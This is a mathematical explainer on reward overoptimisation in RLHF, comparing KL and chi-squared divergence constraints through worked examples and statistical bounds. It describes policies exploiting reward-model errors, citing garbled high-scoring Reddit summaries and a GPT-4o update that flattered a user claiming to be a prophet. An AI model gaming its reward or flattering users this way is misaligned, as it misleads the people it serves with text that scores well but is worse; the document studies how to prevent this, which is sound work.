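# Chi-squared and KL-divergence constraints on reward overoptimisation in RLHF

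## Learned rewards, reference policies and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, for example, but most people can say which of two summaries is better. RLHF turns many such comparisons into a numerical score, the reward, and then trains the model to write text that scores highly. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one stage in the "post-training" of current models, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

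The reward model's score is only a proxy for text quality, and with enough training it can keep rising while the text gets worse, a problem called overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to keep the trained model statistically close to the model it started from. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 still measure this closeness with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some researchers now propose chi-squared divergence instead.

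### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. RLHF starts from a reference policy, $\pi_0$, that already produces competent text. This is usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on human-written examples.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) documented an early case at OpenAI in detail in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, starting from a reference policy trained on summaries the posters had written. Hired labellers then made about 64,800 comparisons, each time picking the better of two summaries of the same post. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a simpler example from a public dataset in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human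 Feedback*. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer.

The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to a reward. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}.$$

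Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by one unit, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by two units, to 88%.

To build a reward model, engineers take a language model, remove its output layer and attach one that gives a single number, $\hat r(x,y)$. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of

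$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the scores are the wrong way round. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and comparisons cannot settle where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

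Reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest score. The distribution of the kept responses is itself a policy, which moves further from $\pi_0$ as $n$ increases.

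### Text that scores well and reads badly

The true reward $r$ is what the designers want to maximise but cannot observe directly. The proxy reward $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. To track both during training, an experimenter would need new human judgements at every step, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The large model's score is the gold reward, which an experimenter can compute for any response. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

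Overoptimisation occurs when more proxy reward comes with less true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the proxy reward is a faulty measure of true reward.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with progressively weaker constraints. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the human-written summary said just that. The overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons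 despite obvious interest???", went on about "long term fitness progress" and closed with a crude plea for a change of policy. A post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" These samples keep the gist of the post but hardly anything else that a reader would want from a summary. They follow a template in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, it is "negatively effecting" something else, and the writer begs for help.

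A separate test in the same work suggests a possible source of the begging in the overoptimised summaries. The team took human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. A later 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about a quarter of the time. The begging may have come from the same fault, though this is a guess based on the fact that an optimiser can magnify a small bias of this kind.

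Overoptimised text can also be fluent. Lambert discusses an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded admiringly to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". He writes that preference data can reinforce such flattery when they give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy.

### The density ratio and two divergences

The reference policy would almost never have written the gymnastics summary. The density ratio expresses how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved on a given response (leaving the prompt out of the notation):

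$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

A ratio of 4 means that the trained policy gives the response four times as often as the reference policy does. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and chi-squared divergence is the average ratio minus one, with both averages under the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w], \qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] - 1.$$

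KL is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Chi-squared divergence equals the variance of the density ratio $w$ under the reference policy $\pi_0$, because the average of $w$ under the trained policy $\pi$ equals the average of $w^2$ under $\pi_0$, and the average of $w$ under $\pi_0$ is always 1. Both divergences are zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. Both are infinite if the trained policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. With many prompts, one also averages each divergence over the prompts.

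A toy policy with three possible summaries shows the arithmetic.

| Summary | Reference probability | Trained probability | Density ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The KL divergence is $0.2\log 0.4 + 0.4\log 1 + 0.4\log 4 \approx 0.37$ nats. The chi-squared divergence is $0.2\times 0.4 + 0.4\times 1 + 0.4\times 4 - 1 = 1.08$.

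If the reference policy gave the garbled summary a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, with the difference going to the plain one, and the trained policy stayed the same, the garbled summary's density ratio would rise from 4 to 400. KL divergence would rise to about 2.2 nats, roughly six times its former value, and chi-squared divergence to about 159, nearly 150 times its former value. Chi-squared divergence rises more because it uses the ratio itself, whereas KL divergence uses the ratio's logarithm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a chi-squared penalty may therefore be more effective at preventing the exploitation of a faulty reward, since it penalises behaviour outside the reference distribution more heavily.

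Real responses contain many tokens (the word fragments a language model emits one at a time), and a response's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Stiennon and colleagues label the policy behind the gymnastics summary "KL 250". An average log-ratio of 250 nats corresponds to a density ratio of around $10^{108}$.

### A budget or a penalty

There are two ways to put a divergence $D$ into the training problem. The constrained form sets a budget $K$ and maximises proxy reward within it:

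$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi\|\pi_0) \le K.$$

The penalised form subtracts the divergence from the reward, with a weight $\beta > 0$, the penalty coefficient:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Theorems tend to set a budget for the divergence, while training runs tend to penalise it. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary the reward $\hat r - \beta\log w$. Its average under the trained policy is the KL-penalised objective. They added the second term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

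The penalised and constrained forms give the same set of policies. Suppose that $\pi_\beta$ solves the penalised problem and has divergence $K$. No policy can have more proxy reward without more divergence, because it would then score higher than $\pi_\beta$ on the penalised objective. So $\pi_\beta$ also solves the constrained problem with budget $K$. Conversely, every positive budget that binds has a matching $\beta$, because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and both divergences are convex in them. This $\beta$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the maximum proxy reward increases with the budget.

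However, we can't tell in advance which KL budget a given $\beta$ corresponds to, because that depends on the reward model. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists three policies trained against one reward model with KL coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Their measured KL divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five. With other reward models, a coefficient of 0.05 led to 18.0 nats in one run and 14.0 in another, though the policy in the second run was also larger. PPO only approximates the optimal policies, but the divergence rose as the coefficient fell, which agrees with the theory.

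Best-of-$n$ sampling has no $\beta$, so $n$ controls the divergence from the reference policy instead. The same appendix gives this KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 nats for $n=8$, 3.2 for $n=64$ and 5.2 for $n=512$.

### Proxy gain and error shift

Define the reward error of a response as its proxy reward minus its true reward, $\varepsilon = \hat r - r$. Then $r = \hat r - \varepsilon$ for every response. Averaging under each policy and subtracting gives

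$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}_{\text{true-reward gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]}_{\text{proxy-reward gain}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon]\big)}_{\text{shift in average error}}.$$

This holds whenever the averages are finite. In the toy example, the garbled summary has an error of 4 and the other two have none. Training raises average proxy reward by 0.9, from 1.7 to 2.6, and average error by 1.2, from 0.4 to 1.6. Average true reward therefore changes by $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$, which matches the directly calculated fall from 1.3 to 1.0.

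A constant error on all responses cancels out of the shift in average error, so it does not matter here that comparisons leave the constant undetermined. True reward starts to fall when a further training step adds more error than proxy reward. It falls below its starting level only later, when the total shift exceeds the total gain in proxy reward.

We have good reason to expect the reward model's average error under the reference policy to be small, at least after allowing for the constant, because fitting tends to remove systematic mistakes that raise the loss where training comparisons are plentiful. Mistakes on answers unlike any in the comparisons do not raise the loss. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself. It may then keep doing so for answers far longer than any in the data,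 where extra length no longer helps.

The average error can also be small even when the error on a rare response is large. If the reference policy produces the garbled summary with probability 0.001, the average error under that policy is 0.004, although the error on that summary is still 4. A kind of response that occurs once in a million samples would probably not appear in 100,000 labelled pairs.

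Treating the reference policy as the source of the reward model's training data is a slight idealisation. The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used also included human-written summaries and samples from policies already optimised against earlier reward models. Labelling samples from optimised policies itself helps against overoptimisation, because it reduces the reward model's error on the kinds of outputs the policy now produces.

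Optimisation favours responses with high proxy reward, whether the cause is high true reward or a large positive error. Gao and colleagues work out the mildest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy, and the other half of the proxy's gain is error. Such noise can explain why the gold reward rises less than the proxy, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to failures outside the reward model's training distribution.

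A divergence constraint limits changes in the policy's probabilities but doesn't change the errors in the learned reward. The toy policy's KL divergence is 0.37 nats whether the error on the garbled summary is 4 or 4,000, but the average error shifts by 1.2 in the first case and 1,200 in the second. Any guarantee therefore has to specify how far the average error can shift for a given divergence, and what must be assumed about the error for that bound to be useful.

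## How a divergence bounds the change in an average

Training moves probability from some responses to others, and the average of any quantity $g(y)$ moves with it. In what follows $g$ will usually be the reward error, but the inequalities hold for any function of the response. Let $\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$ be its average under the reference policy. Averaging $g$ under the trained policy is the same as averaging $wg$ under the reference policy, where the density ratio $w$ has an average of 1. So

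$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)(g-\mu)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of $w$ and $g$ under the reference policy. The average error therefore changes only if training favours responses with unusually high or low errors. A divergence measures how far $w$ is from 1. The distribution of $g$ determines whether limiting the divergence also limits the covariance.

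Suppose a reward model is right about every response except one. The reference policy produces the faulty response with probability 0.0001, and its proxy reward is 100 higher than its true reward. Training raises its probability to 0.05 and scales the others down in proportion, so the density ratio is 500 on the faulty response and about 0.95 everywhere else. The average error rises from 0.01 to 5, a shift of 4.99. The divergences are

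$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.05\log 500 + 0.95\log\tfrac{0.95}{0.9999} \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}, \qquad \chi^2 = 0.05\times 500 + 0.95\times\tfrac{0.95}{0.9999} - 1 \approx 24.9.$$

A KL divergence of 0.26 nats is small for RLHF. The summarisation policies described earlier all had divergences of at least 3.8 nats.

### Chi-squared divergence and the variance

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|\mathbb{E}[UV]| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[U^2]\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]}$ for any two random variables $U$ and $V$. Take $U = w-1$ and $V = g-\mu$, with both averages under the reference policy. Then $\mathbb{E}[U^2]$ is the variance of the density ratio, which equals the chi-squared divergence, and $\mathbb{E}[V^2]$ is the variance of $g$. This gives

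$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(g)\;\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

The inequality requires only that $g$ have finite variance under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* derives its guarantee for chi-squared penalties from the same inequality.

In the example, the error has variance $100^2 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999 = 0.9999$, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.9999\times 24.9} \approx 4.99$, exactly the true shift. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when $w-1$ is proportional to $g-\mu$, that is, when the density ratio is a straight-line function of $g$. This is true here because the error and the density ratio each take only two values, so a straight line passes through both points.

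In a real training run, the policy might also change its tone or formatting in ways unrelated to the reward error. These changes would raise the chi-squared divergence without changing the average error, so the bound would still hold but would overstate the shift.

Statisticians know the inequality in a rearranged form, as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. John Hammersley published it in 1950, and Douglas Chapman and Herbert Robbins found it independently in 1951. They were looking for a lower limit on the variance of an estimator, a rule for guessing an unknown parameter $\theta$ from data. *Classical asymptotics in statistics*, a chapter of lecture notes by Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu, derives it by letting the estimator $\hat\theta$ play the part of $g$. The two distributions are then $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta'}$, the distributions of the data under two values of the parameter. Solving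 for the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(\hat\theta) \ge \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}[\hat\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\hat\theta]\big)^2}{\chi^2(P_{\theta'}\|P_{\theta})}.$$

The mean of an unbiased estimator equals the parameter, so the numerator becomes $(\theta'-\theta)^2$. When $\theta'$ is close to $\theta$, the chi-squared divergence is approximately $(\theta'-\theta)^2 I(\theta)$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distribution changes with the parameter. The limit as $\theta'$ approaches $\theta$ is the Cramér–Rao bound, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\hat\theta) \ge 1/I(\theta)$.

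A simple example is estimating the unknown mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from one observation. Two such distributions whose means differ by $\delta$ have chi-squared divergence $\exp(\delta^2)-1$, so the lower limit on the variance of the estimate is $\delta^2/(\exp(\delta^2)-1)$. This limit is 0.58 at $\delta = 1$ and rises to 1 as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, which matches the variance from using the observation itself as the estimate. Statisticians use the inequality to find the smallest possible variance for a given shift in the average, whereas in RLHF the shift is the unknown. *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) is a textbook that covers information measures and their use in statistics.

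### KL divergence and the tails

For KL divergence, the argument starts from a formula due to Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. For any function $h$ of the response such that $\exp(h)$ has a finite average under the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(h)].$$

To prove it, reweight the reference policy by $\exp(h)$, an operation known as exponential tilting. The result is a new policy,

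$$\pi_h(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(h(y))}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(h)]}.$$

The logarithm of $\pi/\pi_h$ is $\log w - h + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(h)]$. Averaging under $\pi$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_h) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] + \log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(h)].$$

The left-hand side is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and the formula follows. Equality holds when $\pi$ is the tilted policy $\pi_h$.

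Now set $h = \lambda(g-\mu)$ for some positive number $\lambda$ and divide by $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(\lambda(g-\mu))\big].$$

Any $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so we can choose the one that gives the tightest bound. A small $\lambda$ makes the first term large, and a large $\lambda$ usually makes the second term large. The tails of $g$ matter because the exponential grows so quickly that rare, large values of $g$ can dominate the average of the exponential.

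The function $g$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$ if $\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(\lambda(g-\mu))] \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.) A normal distribution meets the condition with equality when $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Under this assumption the bound becomes $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. It is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal, and their sum is

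$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

Repeating the argument with $-g$ shows that the average can fall by at most the same amount. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives this proof with the reward as $g$, which limits how much a policy can raise the average reward within a KL budget. It takes the general result from the textbook *Concentration Inequalities* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2013). The textbook's lemma also proves the converse, that if the average of $g$ can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for every policy with finite KL divergence, then $g$ must satisfy the exponential condition for every positive $\lambda$.

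Some quantities have heavier upper tails than a normal distribution, but $\exp(\lambda g)$ still has a finite average when $\lambda$ is small. Mroueh covers these with a sub-gamma condition,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(\lambda(g-\mu))\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2(1-c\lambda)} \quad\text{for } 0<\lambda<1/c,$$

where $c$ is a second constant, in the units of $g$. Writing $s = \lambda/(1-c\lambda)$ turns $1/\lambda$ into $1/s + c$, and the bound becomes $\mathrm{KL}/s + s\sigma^2/2 + c\,\mathrm{KL}$. The best $s$ is the same as the best $\lambda$ was before, so

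$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)} + c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

If $g$ has an upper tail so heavy that $\exp(\lambda g)$ has an infinite average for every positive $\lambda$, the right-hand side of the Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite. The bound then places no limit on how much the average of $g$ can rise, however small the KL divergence is.

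If $g$ always lies between two known values $a$ and $b$, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound with no further assumption about its tails. The total variation distance between the two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The average of $g$ can move by at most $b-a$ times that distance, so the shift is at most $(b-a)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This is the sub-Gaussian bound with $\sigma = (b-a)/2$.

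Mroueh doesn't think it is realistic to assume that rewards are bounded, since a typical reward model ends in a linear layer whose output has no upper or lower limit. Pinsker's inequality also becomes useless above 2 nats, because its bound on the total variation distance between two policies, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, is then more than 1, and that distance can never exceed 1.

### The sub-Gaussian constant of a rare error

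In the rare-response example, the error's standard deviation under the reference policy can't be used as $\sigma$ in the KL bound. It is almost exactly 1, which would give a bound of $\sqrt{2\times 0.262} \approx 0.72$, but the true shift is 4.99, about seven times larger.

The mistake is in the constant. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponential for the faulty response is about $\exp(10) \approx 22{,}000$. That response has probability 0.0001, and the logarithm of the average exponential is 1.16. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 it would be 0.005, so this error is not sub-Gaussian with constant 1. The standard deviation is only a lower bound on the sub-Gaussian constant. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) proves that, for a variable with two possible values, the two are equal only when each value has probability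 one half.

Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul found the right constant for two-valued variables in 1998. According to *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012), their inequality has served in the analysis of inference algorithms for neural networks. Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, gives a direct proof. For a variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the smallest valid constant satisfies

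$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-2p}{2\log\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ this gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.054$. Multiplying the variable by 100 multiplies $\sigma$ by 100, so the error has $\sigma \approx 23.3$. The KL bound is then $23.3\times\sqrt{2\times0.262} \approx 16.9$. The bound holds, but it is more than three times the actual shift. If we knew only that the error lies between 0 and 100, we would have to use Pinsker's inequality, which gives a bound of 36.2.

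Making a mistake rarer lowers its sub-Gaussian constant $\sigma$ only slowly. If the faulty response had a reference probability of one in 100 million, the standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.01, but $\sigma$ would fall only from 23.3 to 16.5. For small $p$, the variance shrinks in proportion to $p$, whereas $\sigma^2$ shrinks like $1/\log(1/p)$.

The constant of 23.3 can't be improved for the original example. Schlemm proves that when $p$ is not one half, the Kearns–Saul inequality holds with equality at exactly one non-zero value of the exponent. Tilting the reference policy by that amount changes the probability of the faulty response from $p$ to $1-p$, where the KL bound is exact. The table shows the bounds for four trained probabilities, each starting from 0.0001.

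| Trained probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | True shift | Chi-squared bound | KL bound, σ ≈ 23.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 24.9 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 2,499 | 49.99 | 49.99 | 65.2 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 9,997 | 99.98 | 99.98 | 99.98 |

The bound uses the same constant for all four rows. That constant must be large enough for the last row, which makes it far too large for the first, where the bound is almost 14 times the shift.

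This slack comes from summarising the error by a single number, not from KL divergence itself. The trained policy here is an exponential tilt of the reference policy, so the Donsker–Varadhan formula also gives 4.99 when it uses the exact average exponential and the best $\lambda$. The sub-gamma bound falls between this value and the single-number bound. Bernstein's inequality shows that a variable with a known variance and an upper limit is sub-gamma, with $\sigma$ equal to the standard deviation and $c$ equal to a third of the largest deviation above the mean. For the rare error $c \approx 33.3$, and the bound is $0.72 + 33.3\times 0.262 \approx 9.5$. So the standard deviation can appear in a KL bound, but only with a linear term added, which here supplies more than nine-tenths of the total.

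The KL bound is tighter, however, when $g$ is normally distributed. Suppose $g$ has standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and training raises its average by $\delta$ through exponential tilting, which leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. The KL divergence is then $\delta^2/2$, and the KL bound is exactly $\delta$, the actual change. The chi-squared divergence is $\exp(\delta^2)-1$, as in the estimation problem, so for $\delta = 3$ the chi-squared bound is about 90. The chi-squared bound requires a weaker assumption, but it may be too loose to be useful once the policy has moved some distance from the reference.

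### Selection bias in data analysis

In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) applied the KL argument to a statistical problem with nearly the same structure as overoptimisation. An analyst computes many estimates from one dataset and reports the one that looks most interesting. In their example, Alice has data on 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene whose activity correlates most strongly with weight change. If somebody repeats the study, that correlation will probably be weaker, because Alice's choice depended partly on the gene's true correlation and partly on chance in her dataset.

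Call the estimates $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and their true values $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$, where a true value is the average over repeated datasets. Let $T$ be the index of the reported estimate. The selection bias is the average of $\phi_T-\mu_T$. If every $\phi_i-\mu_i$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$, Russo and Zou prove that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)},$$

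where $I(T;\phi)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, itself a kind of average KL divergence. They fix an index $i$ and compare the distribution of $\phi_i$ over all datasets with its distribution over the datasets in which the analyst chooses $i$. The KL inequality limits the difference between the two averages. They then average over $i$. The KL divergences average to at most the mutual information, and Jensen's inequality takes care of the square root.

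In RLHF, the estimate is the proxy reward and the true value is the true reward. The distribution before selection is the reference policy, and the distribution after selection is the trained policy.

If Alice had fixed her choice in advance, the mutual information would be zero and so would the bias. At the opposite extreme, an analyst reports the largest of $m$ independent, normally distributed estimates whose true values are all zero. The mutual information is then $\log m$, and the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. For $m = 1{,}000$ the bound is $3.7\sigma$, while the largest estimate actually averages about $3.2\sigma$. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Reporting a random pick from the top $m_0$ estimates instead lowers the bound to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(m/m_0)}$, or $2.1\sigma$ for the top 100 of 1,000.

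A choice can depend heavily on the data and still cause no bias. For example, researchers often keep only the biomarkers with high variance. If the data are normally distributed, the sample mean is independent of the sample variance, so choosing the marker with the largest sample variance leaves its estimated mean unbiased. By the covariance identity, selection shifts the average error only if it is related to the error. Russo and Zou also give a case where their bound is very loose. An analyst uses the value of the first estimate to decide which of the others to report, and the others are all independent of the first. The mutual information can then be about $\log m$, but there is no bias.

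Their remedy also has a counterpart in RLHF. The analyst can draw an estimate at random, with probability proportional to an exponential of its value, instead of always reporting the largest. This is exponential tilting of a uniform distribution. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 real effects hidden among 100,000 null ones, making 100 selections each time. The randomised rule had much less bias than taking the top 100. When the effects were strong, both rules found real ones almost every time, but at intermediate strengths the randomised rule made more wrong picks.

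The analogy is limited because a reward model's errors are fixed once its training ends, and drawing more responses from the policy does not reduce them. An analyst can reduce the noise by collecting more data, since the constant for an average of $n$ independent observations is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The mathematics still applies to reward models, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trace the square-root dependence of reward on KL divergence to Russo and Zou's analysis.

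### From KL divergence to a cap on the density ratio

A chi-squared budget always implies a KL budget. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log w$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $w$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w] \le \log\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = \log\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\big).$$

In the rare-response example the right-hand side is 3.25 and the KL divergence is 0.26. There is no reverse inequality that bounds the chi-squared divergence in terms of the KL divergence. Suppose a response has reference probability $\exp(-100)$, which is not unusual for a particular passage of a few dozen words. If training raises that probability to 0.01, the KL divergence is only 0.94 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about $10^{39}$. If training raises it only to 0.001, the KL divergence is 0.09 nats and the chi-squared divergence is still above $10^{37}$.

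The two budgets therefore limit rare responses very differently. If a response has a reference probability of one in 100 million, a KL budget of 0.26 nats allows training to raise that probability to about 0.019. A chi-squared budget of 24.9 allows only 0.0005, roughly a fortieth as much. Both budgets allowed 0.05 when the reference probability was 0.0001.

KL and chi-squared divergence both belong to a family named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, for $\alpha > 0$ and $\alpha \neq 1$, is

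$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the divergence never decreases as the order rises. The inequality $\mathrm{KL} \le \log(1+\chi^2)$ is a special case. For the rare-response policy, the divergences of order 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and infinity are 0.26, 1.43, 3.25, 5.22 and 6.21.

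A budget at infinite order caps the density ratio at some number $C$ for every response. The shift in the average of $g$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w(g-\mu)]$, which is at most $C$ times the average of the positive part of $g-\mu$. Deviations above the mean balance deviations below it, so that average is half the mean absolute deviation, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] \le \frac{C}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|g-\mu|.$$

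The bound needs only a finite mean. In the example, $C = 500$ and the mean absolute deviation is 0.02, so the bound is 5.00. But such a cap is very strict for long text, because the tokens' ratios multiply. On a 200-token response, a cap of 500 lets the policy raise each token's probability by only about 3% if it spreads the increase evenly.

Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, covers the orders between 1 (KL divergence) and 2 (chi-squared). A finite divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ limits the shift if $|g|$ raised to the power $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ has a finite average. That power is 2 for chi-squared and 11 at order 1.1, and it grows without limit as the order approaches 1. For KL divergence itself, the exponential of $|g|$ must have a finite average, which is a stronger condition than every power having one.

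| Constraint | Condition on $g$ under the reference policy | Bound on a rise in the average | Rare-response example (true shift 4.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Exponential moments: sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ | 16.9 |
| KL divergence | Exponential moments for small $\lambda$: sub-gamma with constants $\sigma$ and $c$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 9.5 |
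| Chi-squared divergence | Finite variance | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(g)\,\chi^2}$ | 4.99 |
| Density ratio at most $C$ | Finite mean | $\tfrac{C}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\lvert g-\mu\rvert$ | 5.00 |

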